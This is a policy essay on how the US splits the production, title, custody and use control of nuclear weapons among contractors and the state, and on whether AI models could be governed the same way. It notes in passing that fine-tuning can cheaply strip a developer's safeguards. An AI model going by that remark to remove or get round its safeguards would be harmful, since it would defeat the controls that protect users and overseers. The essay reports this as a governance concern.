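# Private production and state custody of weapons, and whether AI models can be divided the same way

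## Who builds, who holds and who may use a weapon

In the United States, private companies build most of the weapons that the armed forces use, including those that carry nuclear warheads. Lockheed Martin makes the Trident missile, and Electric Boat, a division of General Dynamics, builds the submarines that launch it. Contractors also run the government laboratories that design the warheads. But the state owns, stores and guards the warheads, and only the President can decide to use them, so these companies are not considered nuclear powers.

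The same armed forces now buy artificial intelligence (AI) from private developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in The Cairo Review, recounts that several heads of AI companies have put advanced AI in the same class of risk as nuclear weapons. This comparison raises the question of whether an AI developer could be a contractor like Lockheed Martin, which builds weapons for the state but has no power of its own to use them, or whether a developer that has the model already has the weapon.

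### Production, title, custody and use

A fighter aircraft such as the F-35 is subject to several kinds of control that people often confuse. Production means designing, building and maintaining the aircraft, and Lockheed Martin and its suppliers do most of that work. Title is legal ownership, which passes to the government. Custody is responsibility for the physical thing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines custody of a nuclear weapon as responsibility for controlling it, for moving or transferring it, and for access to it. The Air Force unit that keeps the fighter in a hangar and decides who may go near it has that responsibility for the fighter. When an aircraft goes to a contractor's plant for an overhaul, the contractor has custody while the government keeps title.

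Use authority is the legal power to order the use of a weapon. For a fighter jet on an ordinary mission, this authority runs from the President down through a chain of commanders, who delegate much of it. The Department of Defense names the President as the "sole authority" for the use of nuclear weapons.

Use control covers the technical means that stop a holder from using a weapon without authority. An ordinary bomb has almost none, so a pilot who took off without orders could drop it. A nuclear bomb in the same aircraft may have a permissive action link, which the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes as a device that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. The department's own definition of use control also includes procedures and guards, but the code lock has the closest parallel in software. Even inside the government, separate bodies make and hold warheads.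 The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, is in charge of designing and producing them, and the military has custody of them for most of their lives.

An AI model of the kind behind Claude or ChatGPT is physically a file of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust the weights using an enormous body of text and other data until the model responds well, and then the developer fixes their values. Running the finished model to get answers or actions is called inference, and for the largest models it takes racks of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a far smaller scale, that changes how an existing model behaves. It can teach the model a new task, but *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that it can also remove a developer's safeguards easily and cheaply. Most customers never handle the weights.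 They send requests to machines run by the developer or a cloud company and receive answers. In the terms used for the fighter, such customers have neither title nor custody, and are closer to someone who hires an aircraft and its pilot by the hour.

### What people objected to in the 1930s

Governments argued over private arms-making between the two world wars. In Article 8 of its Covenant, the League of Nations declared the private manufacture of munitions "open to grave objections" and asked its Council to advise on preventing the "evil effects". The Covenant does not specify those effects. Arms Control Law's *The Private Manufacture of Arms and its “Evil Effects” under International Law* (2012), a legal commentary, supposes that the drafters feared manufacturers would push states into arms races and war for profit. For some years, critics accused manufacturers of more than they could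 prove. Campaigners often quoted a 1921 League report that accused arms firms of bribery, but the British Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, told the Commons that he could find no reference in it to any evidence (Hansard, 1934).

A U.S. Senate committee under Gerald Nye opened hearings in September 1934 and, according to Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial* (2014), had the power to seize company letters. Its findings, published in the U.S. Senate's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936), mostly concern the companies' sales methods. Almost all the firms it investigated had at times given favours and commissions that amounted to bribery of foreign officials or their friends. Companies told Colombia and Peru about each other's planned purchases. While Congress was considering a $617 million naval bill, the president of the shipbuilder Bath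 Iron Works asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a Japanese war-scare story, although the newspaper that first ran it had already discredited its source. The senators did not claim that arms makers had started wars by themselves, but they thought it dangerous to leave such firms free to "goad and frighten nations into military activity". The Press Association's *Munition Makers* reported in April 1936 that four of the seven senators recommended that the government own enough plant to build all its warships and supply much of its ordnance, while the other three preferred strict supervision.

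Britain asked a Royal Commission whether the country should prohibit private arms manufacture and give the state a monopoly (the terms of reference are in The National Archives' *Royal Commission on the Private Manufacture of and Trading in Arms*). David Lloyd George and Christopher Addison, who had both run the Ministry of Munitions during the First World War, told the commissioners that it should. The commissioners unanimously disagreed. The Spectator's *The State and the Arms Industry* (1936) explains that an arms industry has to grow very fast in an emergency, and that in quiet years foreign orders and adaptable civilian factories maintain the spare plant and skilled labour this requires. *Arming All Sides* puts more weight on the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Maurice Hankey, who lobbied hard for the private firms, and both explanations may be true.

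The commissioners still wanted limits on profits and a minister with executive power over supply. They had also found that a British firm had allowed its agent to offer a £50,000 bribe abroad, though it was never paid. The Labour member Philip Noel-Baker read that passage of their report to the Commons and said the intended recipient was a head of state (Hansard, 1937).

All of this concerns money and influence. Hardly anyone seems to have worried that Vickers or du Pont would use its own weapons, presumably because a battleship needs a crew and rifles need people willing to carry them. The closest thing to an objection about possession concerned John Ball, whose Soley Armament Company sold off the British government's surplus small arms. The U.S. Senate committee quoted a letter in which Ball wrote that selling a big block of the company's stocks "could alter the political balance of power"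 among smaller states. But even Ball could only choose the buyer, which had to be a government or faction with soldiers to use the weapons.

### Is the maker of a model already armed?

On one view, a state can buy models much as it buys missiles. The weights are a file, so a developer can deliver a copy for the government to run on its own machines. Security clearances, export controls and contract terms can bind an AI company as they bind any other defence supplier, and the state has long experience of contractors whose products are more destructive than software. The Cairo Review predicts that the leading developers in the United States will stay in private hands but work under clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis, much like the existing defence industry. Supporters can add that a model needs chips and electricity to run, and that most military uses also require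 aircraft or missiles, which an AI company does not have.

The opposing view is that a developer still has its model after delivering it, whereas Lockheed Martin no longer has a missile it has delivered. The developer also has the staff who know how to run the model and access to the computers, so it could use the model without recruiting soldiers. Klyman and Piliero note that moving reactors, fuel and centrifuges across a border is relatively easy to notice, but that similar restraint is difficult with models because they are digital. They add that models have no separate "mode" for peaceful use, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs might also help someone make a neurotoxin. Private firms also lead governments in building models. By Klyman and Piliero's count, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

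Anthropic's Mythos model shows why this worries people. In 2026 the company judged Mythos too capable at cyber operations for general release and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. By June, according to press reports that The Cairo Review cites, the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, which meant that a private company had the same espionage tool as the agency it supplied.

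The strength of the second view depends on how close the model is to being a complete weapon by itself. It looks strong for finding and exploiting flaws in software, where the weights, some computers and a network connection may be nearly the whole weapon. For helping an air force choose targets, the model is one component among many, and a company that has the model but no missiles has about as much military power as a maker of gunsights. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip company Nvidia, rejects the nuclear comparison altogether because people use Nvidia's chips for video games and medical imaging, and nobody recommends atomic bombs to their family. His argument is fair for chips but weaker for a model that its own developer has decided the public should not have.

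*AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) illustrates the worry with a fictional scenario. The reader is President Truman in mid-1945, facing an invasion of Japan, and the atomic bomb belongs to a private company called McBombalds. Its head, J. Robert Oppenheimer, telephones to report a successful test and two bombs in stock. Truman offers to buy both, but Oppenheimer replies that the board is not comfortable with their use on Japanese cities. McBombalds will either stage a demonstration somewhere uninhabited or ship a bomb with a switch that disarms it over any population centre. The company will keep maintaining its own arsenal, and it can turn the switch off on those bombs.

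Torenberg was writing about the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, over limits on military use of Claude. The publisher was a16z (Andreessen Horowitz), a venture-capital firm that employs Torenberg and invests in technology companies. The firm is hardly neutral on how the government should treat AI developers, although a notice on the page attributes such views to the individual writers.

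The story works because it reverses use control. In the real nuclear arsenal, the state locks weapons so that the people holding them cannot fire without its permission. McBombalds locks the weapon so that the state needs the company's permission to fire, and keeps unlocked ones for itself. The board's refusal corresponds to a usage policy, a developer's contractual limits on what customers may do with its model.

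As an analogy for AI, the story is unfair to developers because a bomb has a single function, whereas a developer has an ordinary commercial reason to keep its model, since programmers and businesses pay to use it. The story is also too mild, because McBombalds has to build its private arsenal bomb by bomb, while the copy a developer keeps costs it nothing extra. Torenberg concedes that the right answer for Truman "is not obvious", and the whole argument depends on AI being roughly what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes it to be. If it is, Torenberg thinks the only choice left is whom to trust with such a weapon, and asks anyone who would deny it to the elected government to justify giving the power to someone else. That demand is reasonable, but Torenberg treats trust as a single decision, and the example of the fighter aircraft suggests that a state can assign different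 kinds of control separately.

### Five questions for any arrangement

The Cairo Review argues that "nationalization" is too blunt a word for the issue, and focuses instead on custody, access and the right to decide. Five such questions apply equally to a warhead, a fighter jet and an AI model.

1. Who owns the thing? Title settles who may sell it, lend it or scrap it. It is a poor guide to who controls it from day to day, and with software the state often buys a licence and never acquires title at all.

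2. Who physically holds it? For a fighter the answer is a hangar and the unit that guards it. For a model it is whichever machines store the weights, and the people who can log in to them. A government that reaches a model only through the developer's servers leaves custody with the developer, whatever rights the contract grants.

3. Who can make it work? Holding a weapon may not be enough. A thief with a locked warhead lacks the code, and a government with the weights of a large model still needs the chips and the engineers to run it. The model's training may also lead it to refuse some of the holder's requests.

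4. Who can keep it working? Aircraft need spare parts and software updates for decades, so the buyer comes to depend on the maker's survival. The U.S. Senate committee found that the War Department of the 1930s encouraged arms firms to sell modern equipment abroad so that they would still exist in the next war, and that it ranked this above protecting secrets. AI developers replace their best models within months, which makes a copy that nobody updates a wasting asset.

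5. Who else has one? A maker of weapons keeps the designs after delivery and may license them elsewhere. In the First World War, the same committee noted, German submarines that sank American ships used Electric Boat's patents. Germany still had to build the submarines. Anyone who obtains a copy of a model's weights has the finished product, and the developer has had one all along.

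## How contractors run the US nuclear weapons complex

The United States government owns the laboratories that design its nuclear warheads and the main plants that make and assemble them, and it hires companies to run these sites. This arrangement is usually called government-owned, contractor-operated, or GOCO. It goes back to the wartime bomb project, when the Army hired corporations to operate its plants. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the plants on 1 January 1947 and kept the practice. Buck (1983) points out in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* that this extended into peacetime a system the government had used only in national emergencies. The Commission no longer exists, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) now does its weapons work, although the statutes still refer to "the Commission".

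### What the law reserves to the state

The arrangement starts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. The Act lets the agency produce atomic weapons or their parts only with the President's "express consent and direction", which it must obtain at least once a year. The President may then direct it to deliver weapons to the Department of Defense. Otherwise, it is a crime for anyone, anywhere in the world, to help develop an atomic weapon or to make, acquire, possess, transfer or use one. The penalty is 25 years to life in prison and a fine of up to $2 million.

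The contractor system depends on the exception for work the President has authorised. A technician who assembles a bomb in Texas under an NNSA contract commits no offence, but if the technician did the same work for the employer's own purposes, both would be committing one of the most serious federal crimes.

The Act also determines who owns the plants that make plutonium and enriched uranium, known in law as "special nuclear material". Under the U.S. Code, the government is the exclusive owner of these facilities, except for licensed plants, those of a since-privatised enrichment corporation, and research facilities too small to yield enough for a weapon "within a reasonable period of time". Congress thus based the research exemption on a facility's production capability. When the agency hires a company to produce material in a state-owned plant, the contract must require the company to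 report on its work, accept inspection, follow the agency's security rules and seek permission before it subcontracts.

Until 1964 the federal government also owned all the special nuclear material in the country, and power companies had to lease their reactor fuel. That year Congress passed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act, which ended the government's automatic title to the material and, from mid-1973, barred the Commission from leasing fuel to power companies, so they had to buy it (Statutes at Large, 1964). Buck describes the Act as the end of an eighteen-year monopoly, after which a full nuclear industry became possible.

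The change gave private owners only limited rights. An owner still needed a licence to hold the material or transfer it, and the Commission could requisition it for just compensation. Congress kept a programme of government control over the material "whether owned by the Government or others", and left the ban on private weapons unchanged.

In 1964 Congress gave up the state's claim to own highly enriched uranium but kept control over who may have it. A company can therefore own a plant that handles bomb-grade uranium. One such company is Nuclear Fuel Services in Tennessee, which makes fuel for the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers (McMiler, 2026, *Navy Taps BWXT for $189M Naval Reactor Fuel Contract*). Naval fuel is highly enriched uranium, and the company holds it under a federal licence.

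### One contract for each site

Each NNSA site has a management-and-operating (M&O) contract, under which one company runs nearly everything there, from research and production to hiring and construction. NNSA spends over $20 billion a year on nine such contracts, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration*, a September 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. NNSA's parent department, the Department of Energy (DOE), carries out 90 percent of its mission through M&O contracts, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration’s Management and Operating Contractors Generally Classified Subcontracts* (2026).

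The contractor is usually a company that exists only to run one site. Two universities and the research organisation Battelle, for example, formed Triad National Security to run Los Alamos. Such a company brings in senior managers and takes over the existing workforce. The government reimburses its allowable costs and also pays a fee, so the parent organisations risk little of their own capital. At all nine sites, the contractor keeps integrated accounts, meaning that its books for the site feed into the department's.

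The state also carries the risk of a nuclear accident. A bad one could ruin any company, so none would plausibly run a warhead plant without this protection. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the Department of Energy indemnifies its contractors against claims from the public, up to a limit that Congress set at $10 billion in 2005 and that rises with inflation. The indemnity applies even when the contractor is at fault, although the department can fine contractors for breaking safety rules. In 2024 Congress renewed the scheme until 2065.

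Who owns an invention depends on what it is and who operates the site. The 1946 Act put all research results under the Commission's control and, as Buck notes, outside the normal patent system. Weapon designs are still secret from the moment someone conceives them, and nobody can patent an invention that is useful only in an atomic weapon. Since the 1980s, universities and non-profit operators have been able to take title to most other inventions and license them to industry, while the government keeps a free licence for its own use. When the operator is a commercial company, the government holds title at first but often waives it. An operator that loses the site usually has to pass its patents to the next operator. An operator might earn royalties for some years on a new radiation detector, but it cannot leave with a warhead design and sell it.

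### Oversight, fees and replacement

Few federal employees supervise this work. Defense Daily's *NNSA Plans To Tweak HR Processes After GAO Recommendations About Recruiting, Retention* reports that six of the contractors employed about 55,000 people. NNSA has roughly 1,800 federal staff. During the government shutdown of October 2025, it sent about 1,400 of them home and kept fewer than 400 at work. Each site has a federal field office, but its officials cannot check everything, so they rely partly on a contractor assurance system, in which the company inspects its own performance and passes the results to NNSA.

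NNSA usually puts pressure on its contractors through the award fee. Each year it sets goals, attaches a sum of money to each, and grades the company afterwards. For the year to September 2025, NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) rated Consolidated Nuclear Security (CNS), which operates the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, "Excellent" overall and awarded it 92 percent of the available fee. CNS earned 95 percent of the $21.1 million attached to the weapons goal. Under a separate plan for a new uranium plant, CNS could earn another $21 million, about two thirds of it for keeping to schedule.

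The evaluators also called the backlog of temporary fire-protection measures "unacceptably high" and found critical errors in a purchasing proposal. On a project to shrink the plant's high-security zone, poor cost estimates led to overruns, and federal officials had to cut the work back. CNS still got its excellent rating, so an operator apparently has to do quite badly before it loses much of its fee.

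Replacing the contractor is a harsher sanction, and it takes years. NNSA once chose Nuclear Production One, a partnership of Fluor and Amentum, to replace CNS at both Y-12 and Pantex, the assembly plant in Texas. Leishman (2021) put the ten-year contract at up to $28 billion and expected CNS to finish by the end of March 2022. NNSA then cancelled the award and announced a new competition for each site. In June 2024 NNSA (2024) selected PanTeXas Deterrence for Pantex, and the company finished taking over that November. CNS still runs Y-12. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which processes tritium for warheads, NNSA (2026) has extended the current contract to September 2027, at an estimated $2.3 billion, while it evaluates rival bids. It cited workforce stability as one reason.

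The same firms keep reappearing in new combinations. Honeywell owns the operators of Kansas City and Sandia and has a share in Nevada, while Fluor has a part in Pantex, Savannah River and the Naval Nuclear Laboratory. The government therefore has fewer firms to choose from than the word "competition" implies. But when it changes the operator, the buildings, the uranium and most of the employees stay where they are. No AI developer could be replaced this way today, because the government would have no working site to hand to a successor.

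### Who does what now

The operators below come from the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026), a list of 7 July 2026.

| Site | Main weapons work | Operator | Parent organisations | Listed end of contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Warhead design, plutonium cores | Triad National Security | Battelle, University of California, Texas A&M | October 2028 |
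| Livermore, California | Warhead design | Lawrence Livermore National Security | Bechtel, University of California, Babcock & Wilcox, Amentum | September 2026 |
| Sandia, New Mexico and California | Engineering of non-nuclear parts | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | Honeywell | April 2027 |
| Kansas City, Missouri | Manufacture of non-nuclear parts | Honeywell Federal Manufacturing & Technologies | Honeywell | September 2030 |
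| Y-12, Tennessee | Enriched-uranium parts | Consolidated Nuclear Security | Bechtel, Leidos, ATK Launch Systems, SOC | September 2027 |
| Pantex, Texas | Assembly and dismantling | PanTeXas Deterrence | BWXT, Fluor, SOC, Texas A&M | October 2029 |

BWXT valued the Pantex contract at about $30 billion if NNSA exercises every option over 20 years. The contract-data service HigherGov puts the potential value of the Y-12 contract, which also covered Pantex until October 2024, at $53.8 billion, up from its earlier figure of $23.2 billion.

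The state owns much less of the industry that builds the missiles and submarines. Lockheed Martin makes the Trident missile. Northrop Grumman is developing Sentinel, the land-based missile that will replace Minuteman III, under a contract worth $13.3 billion when the company won it in 2020. Electric Boat leads construction of the Columbia-class submarine, and HII's Newport News yard builds large sections of it. These companies work largely in their own factories and shipyards and deliver the missiles and submarines without warheads.

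Both industries work on parts such as the reentry body, the casing that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. Lockheed Martin worked with Sandia, Los Alamos, NNSA and the Navy on one for the W76, a Trident warhead (Jamison 2026, *NNSA, Navy Complete First W76 Mk4B Production Unit*). A private missile maker is therefore closely involved with the warhead's hardware, though it never owns the warhead.

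### One bomb, from Tennessee to the Air Force

Many private contractors work on the B61-13, a new bomb for the B-2 and B-21 bombers, before the Air Force gets it. *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program* (Anders, Holl and colleagues, 1983) describes an agreement of March 1953 under which the Department of Defense sets a weapon's specifications and a civilian agency develops and produces the weapon to meet them. Los Alamos and Sandia designed the B61-13, and the Kansas City plant makes many of its non-nuclear parts.

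Employees of the contractor CNS make the canned subassembly at Y-12. This sealed unit holds a bomb's second, thermonuclear stage. The plant is the country's only source of enriched-uranium weapon parts, according to the Department of Energy's *Y-12 National Security Complex*. NNSA (2026) announced in September that Y-12 had finished all the subassemblies the B61-13 programme needs, seven months early.

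Federal couriers drive the subassemblies from Tennessee to Pantex, one of the few stages at which government employees are in charge of the material. Since 2023, anyone who wilfully blocks the couriers' vehicles has risked arrest and a fine of up to $1,000. At Pantex, employees of the contractor PanTeXas Deterrence join the subassembly to the plutonium core, the high explosive and the electronics. They completed the first B61-13 in May 2025. The contractor also employs the armed guards who protect the plant. Couriers then take the finished bomb to the military, where an Air Force munitions unit becomes responsible for it. Civilian and military officials disputed this handover for years before coded locks changed the debate.

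Contractor employees assemble, store and guard a working hydrogen bomb until the couriers collect it, so in the everyday sense they possess it. State custody at this stage depends on the government's control over the contractor, much of it exercised through paperwork. The Department of Energy decides who receives a security clearance, and so who may go near the bomb. The contractor must measure and record the plutonium and uranium it holds, and a national database tracks them. Federal officials may inspect any of the work, and the criminal law applies to anyone who goes beyond what the arrangement allows.

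These controls also work better because a bomb is a physical object, so taking one leaves its storage cell empty. If the directors of PanTeXas Deterrence wanted to keep a bomb, they would need help from many employees, who would risk losing their clearances and going to prison, and the directors would still have no aircraft to drop it. Records are a much weaker safeguard for a file of model weights, because someone can copy the file and leave the original where the records place it.

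### Where oversight has failed

In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12. They reached the outer wall of the building that stores the plant's highly enriched uranium but did not get inside. They painted slogans, splashed blood and hammered on the concrete before a guard confronted them.

A month after the break-in, the Department of Energy's Inspector General reported that guards had become used to false alarms and responded poorly to the real one. A camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for about six months. Responsibility was split between the site operator, B&W Y-12, which maintained the cameras and alarms, and another company, WSI Oak Ridge, which supplied the guards. Federal officials on the site had known of the repair backlog, but some believed that the contractor assurance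 system did not allow them to intervene.

That last finding is the most damaging for the idea of state custody. The government owned the uranium, had a legal right to inspect everything and kept an office at the plant, yet it let its defences decay because it had come to rely on the contractor's account of them. NNSA later put the guards under the site operator, which ended WSI's contract. CNS replaced B&W Y-12 in July 2014, although NNSA had opened that competition before the break-in. The evaluation for 2025 mentions further "unauthorized entries to Y-12", to which CNS responded well, and finds that weaknesses in managing known problems still limit the company's assurance system.

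GAO's recent audits are mostly about money. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025) compares the operators' written policies for estimating the cost of fixed-price construction subcontracts with twelve steps of good practice. None of the seven operators met all twelve, and the one at Savannah River met only one. Together, 252 subcontracts cost $37 million, or 14 percent, more than first estimated. NNSA had approved all seven operators' purchasing systems without making sure that their estimating policies followed the steps.

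The larger projects have done worse. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) reports that overruns on major construction rose from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion by June 2025, and combined delays from 9 years to 30. One remedy would be to separate big projects from the main site contract and give them their own budgets and fees, so that officials can see what each one costs. In its September 2026 audit, GAO found that NNSA had done this for only five of 21 projects and had no clear criteria for when to do it. Some of the overruns came from suppliers and prices, which would have affected a federally run site too. None of the audits cited here found a missing weapon. But a state that struggles to learn from its operator what a building will cost might also struggle to discover something the operator wanted to hide.

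Britain used a similar system and then abandoned it. In 1993 contractors began to run the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs and makes British warheads at Aldermaston and Burghfield, while the Ministry of Defence kept ownership of the sites. By 2020 the operator was a consortium in which Lockheed Martin held 51 percent and Serco and Jacobs held the rest. That November the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, announced that AWE would return to direct government ownership, which it did on 1 July 2021.

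Officially, the ministry ended the commercial arrangements because it expected this to make it more agile in managing the deterrent and give taxpayers better value. It had reason to complain about cost, since the National Audit Office had reported in January 2020 that a new warhead assembly plant at Burghfield was more than £1 billion over budget and six years late, and that the ministry was bearing the financial risk. Although a foreign company led the consortium, ministers did not suggest that it had endangered custody of a warhead.

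The British decision is therefore evidence that GOCO can be poor value, but it is little evidence about whether a contractor might misuse what it holds. The decision also changed less than the word "nationalisation" suggests. AWE remained a company with its own workforce, and it still buys specialist help from private firms. It also kept working with the American plants, and in 2025 CNS hosted AWE technical staff at Y-12.

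### A state factory with private customers

The nuclear sites cannot sell warheads to the public, but one of the Army's contractor-run plants does sell ammunition to civilians. The Army owns the Lake City plant in Independence, Missouri, which makes most of the US military's rifle ammunition. Olin Winchester has run it since October 2020, when it took over from Northrop Grumman, and its contract allows it to make cartridges there for the civilian market as well.

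Civilian orders at Lake City give the Army a larger reserve of capacity, and the Army argues that they keep machines running and skilled workers employed between wars. The British Royal Commission accepted similar reasoning in 1936. The objection is that a government factory ends up supplying customers whom the government has not chosen. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Lake City had made hundreds of millions of rounds for the retail market, and that police had found its ammunition at the scenes of several mass shootings.

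Lake City is probably the closest American precedent for an AI developer that sells similar models to the armed forces and to everyone else. The Army accepts civilian sales because cartridges are small and legal for Americans to own, and because it owns the factory and can end those sales by rewriting the contract. Congress never allowed civilian sales of warheads. A developer such as Anthropic also sells to both military and civilian customers, but it considered at least one model, Mythos, too dangerous for general sale. The government does not own the facilities where Anthropic makes its models, so it cannot end civilian sales by rewriting an operating contract.

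## How custody of nuclear weapons was transferred and their use locked

Civilian couriers now routinely hand finished bombs to Air Force units. In the 1940s and 1950s, officials fought over this step for years, because the civilian agency that made the weapons also kept them and the armed forces wanted custody. By 1961 the armed forces had won the argument almost entirely. The government then began fitting locks to some weapons so that a unit could hold a bomb without being able to set it off.

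The earliest transfer took place in New Mexico on 13 July 1945, three days before the first atomic test. Brigadier General T. F. Farrell gave Louis Slotin, the physicist in charge of assembly, a signed receipt for the plutonium. This formally transferred the plutonium from the Los Alamos scientists to the Army, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a declassified official history by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). The Department of Defense did not gain custody of all the weapons at the services' own storage sites until 14 years later.

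### Why civilians kept the first bombs

After the war, Congress rejected a bill that would have let serving officers help govern the atomic programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead made five civilian commissioners responsible for developing, making and keeping the weapons. Supporters expected civilians to win more cooperation from scientists and to reassure other countries, and thought such a force belonged with civilians who answered directly to the President. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, adds that people feared a military programme would lead to an unthinking arms race and bypass democracy. But the Act also allowed the President to direct the commission "from time to time" to deliver weapons to the armed forces, so a President could end civilian custody without a new law.

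At first the United States had few nuclear weapons to keep in custody. When officials briefed President Truman in April 1947, he was shocked to learn that the country had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no competent team to assemble them. Wellerstein estimates that an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would have taken weeks or longer to launch.

The two sides set out their cases in May 1948 at Sandia Base and Los Alamos. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, argued that the bombs were complex and needed constant inspection and testing by highly skilled people, who would also notice how to improve the designs. He did not think the military could learn to do this. General Kenneth Nichols, who led the services' atomic weapons organisation, replied that a weapon had to be ready in an emergency under a single command, and that the men who would use it in battle needed experience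 handling, assembling and repairing it. In a later memorandum he wrote that authority should run "straight and clean" from the President to the fighting units. He thought that if two bodies controlled one function, somebody might fail to act because nobody was sure whose job it was.

During the same talks, the committee representing the services listed a custodian's duties: to account for the weapons, protect, inspect and repair them, and make them available for training and scientific study. The list did not include deciding to use a weapon. Someone other than the official custodian could perform most of these duties, and the commission soon delegated many of them.

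A month later the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to England and West Germany, but the bombs stayed in the United States. In July the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, asked him to transfer the stockpile, and Truman refused. He said publicly that custody was "the proper function of the civil authorities", and in his formal reply he also cited the close relation between custody and weapons research. He had told Forrestal that he might reconsider after the autumn elections, so domestic politics may also have played a part.

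Truman's public reason had a weakness, because the armed forces had been under a civilian Secretary of Defense since 1947. By law, the secretary could not have been a regular officer on active duty in the previous ten years. A bomb in an Air Force bunker would therefore still be under a civilian's authority. The commission could offer a second set of civilians, outside the chain of command that would fight the war.

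The technical argument did not last long either. By 1950, Site Baker, one of the permanent storage sites, had 11 commission employees and about 500 military personnel. Under the commission's supervision, the soldiers guarded, inspected, maintained and assembled the bombs. The commission had too few people to do this work and no plan to hire more. It controlled the contractor-run plants in a similar way, with a few officials relying on a much larger workforce that the commission did not employ.

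### The removable capsule

Civilian custody could be effective even at a military site because the plutonium or uranium in early bombs was in a removable capsule. The rest of the weapon, called the non-nuclear assembly, included the high explosive, electronics and casing, and could not produce a nuclear explosion without the capsule. On some later models, such as the Mark 5, the crew could insert the capsule during the flight to the target. One organisation could therefore keep the assembly while another kept the capsule hundreds or thousands of miles away.

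Truman made use of this in the summer of 1950, after war began in Korea, by allowing the military to store non-nuclear assemblies in Britain, on Guam and on aircraft carriers. One carrier left for the Mediterranean that September with 11 on board. The capsules, without which the assemblies could not cause a nuclear explosion, stayed in the United States with the commission, which would send them by fast transport aircraft if the President ordered it. Keeping the bulky parts beside the bombers saved the Air Force time.

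In April 1951 Truman went further and transferred a small number of nuclear capsules. Gordon Dean, the commission's chairman, heard about the request indirectly and telephoned the White House. By the time he arrived on 6 April, Truman had already decided. He made General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, his personal representative for custody of the weapons, which reached Guam in late June. Dean took this to mean that civilians no longer had charge of part of the country's wartime stockpile, according to a commission paper attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, which Belk, a White House aide, wrote in 1961. At least one of Dean's fellow commissioners thought the commission's custody was already "an empty concept".

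Around the same time, the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected as "untimely" a proposal to give the services enough capsules for all the assemblies they had abroad. But that December they asked for a larger share of the weapons and complained that divided responsibility was harming the country.

Dean (1952) called this complaint "an assertion unsupported by evidence". The commission had met every request for weapons to deploy, he wrote, and tests suggested that its plan for an emergency handover would cause no delay. But he conceded that the military could now take over maintenance and security completely. The remaining questions were about policy and concerned how the custodian should relate to domestic and international affairs. He also wanted the commission to keep a reserve, partly to have weapons on hand to modernise.

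Dean objected more strongly to the Joint Chiefs' written claim that they, under the President, must decide where, how and in what numbers the armed forces would use atomic weapons. He pointed out that the President might want to set conditions on when and where they were used, after hearing from civilian advisers too. Dean seems to have worried that generals who held the weapons would come to assume that the details of their use were a military matter.

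### The agreement of 1952

*Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (Lay, 1952) set out the terms of a settlement that Truman approved on 10 September 1952. The Department of Defense would have custody of all atomic weapons outside the continental United States, and of as many within it as it needed for "operational flexibility and military readiness". The commission would keep custody of the rest. The military would guard every storage site, including the commission's, and the commission would have access to weapons in military custody to inspect or modify them. The military would state how many weapons it needed, the commission would propose what it could make, and the President would choose the production programme.

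Under a separate clause, if the President decided to use atomic weapons, he would authorise the Secretary of Defense to do so "under such conditions as the President may specify". The agreement expressly made the military's custody at home subject to this clause, so a unit that held a bomb still needed authorisation to use it.

This is the clearest early statement that custody of nuclear weapons is separate from the authority to use them, but only discipline and procedure enforced the separation. A unit with a complete bomb and an aircraft was physically able to use the bomb. The agreement also set no limit on the number of weapons that readiness might require.

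### Eisenhower's transfers

The next request was for custody of all atomic weapons. In the Department of Defense's *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons* (1953), the acting Secretary of Defense argued that atomic weapons were "not basically different from other weapons", since each was part of a system that the military had to operate as a whole. He added that coordinating with the commission exposed war plans to people who had no need to know them. The National Security Council (1953) informed President Eisenhower that the acting secretaries of State and Defense had agreed in May to recommend transferring all completed weapons.

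Eisenhower approved less than they asked for. On 20 June 1953 he let the military have enough capsules to match the assemblies it had already deployed, but only on ships and at bases where the United States needed no one else's consent. In December 1954 he approved larger dispersals to bases at home and abroad.

When Eisenhower took office as President in 1953, the United States had about 1,000 nuclear weapons, by Wellerstein's account, and all but a few dozen were in civilian hands. When he left in 1961, it had about 18,000, and the military held 90 percent of them. The official history's totals of 1,161 weapons in mid-1953 and 12,305 in mid-1959 are consistent with this growth.

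Wellerstein attributes the shift to the worsening Cold War, to later commissioners who fought less hard than the early ones, and to changes in the weapons themselves. He finds no single decision behind it. The number of weapons probably mattered too. Eleven civilians could plausibly supervise one depot, but it is hard to see how the commission could have staffed hundreds of sites around the world.

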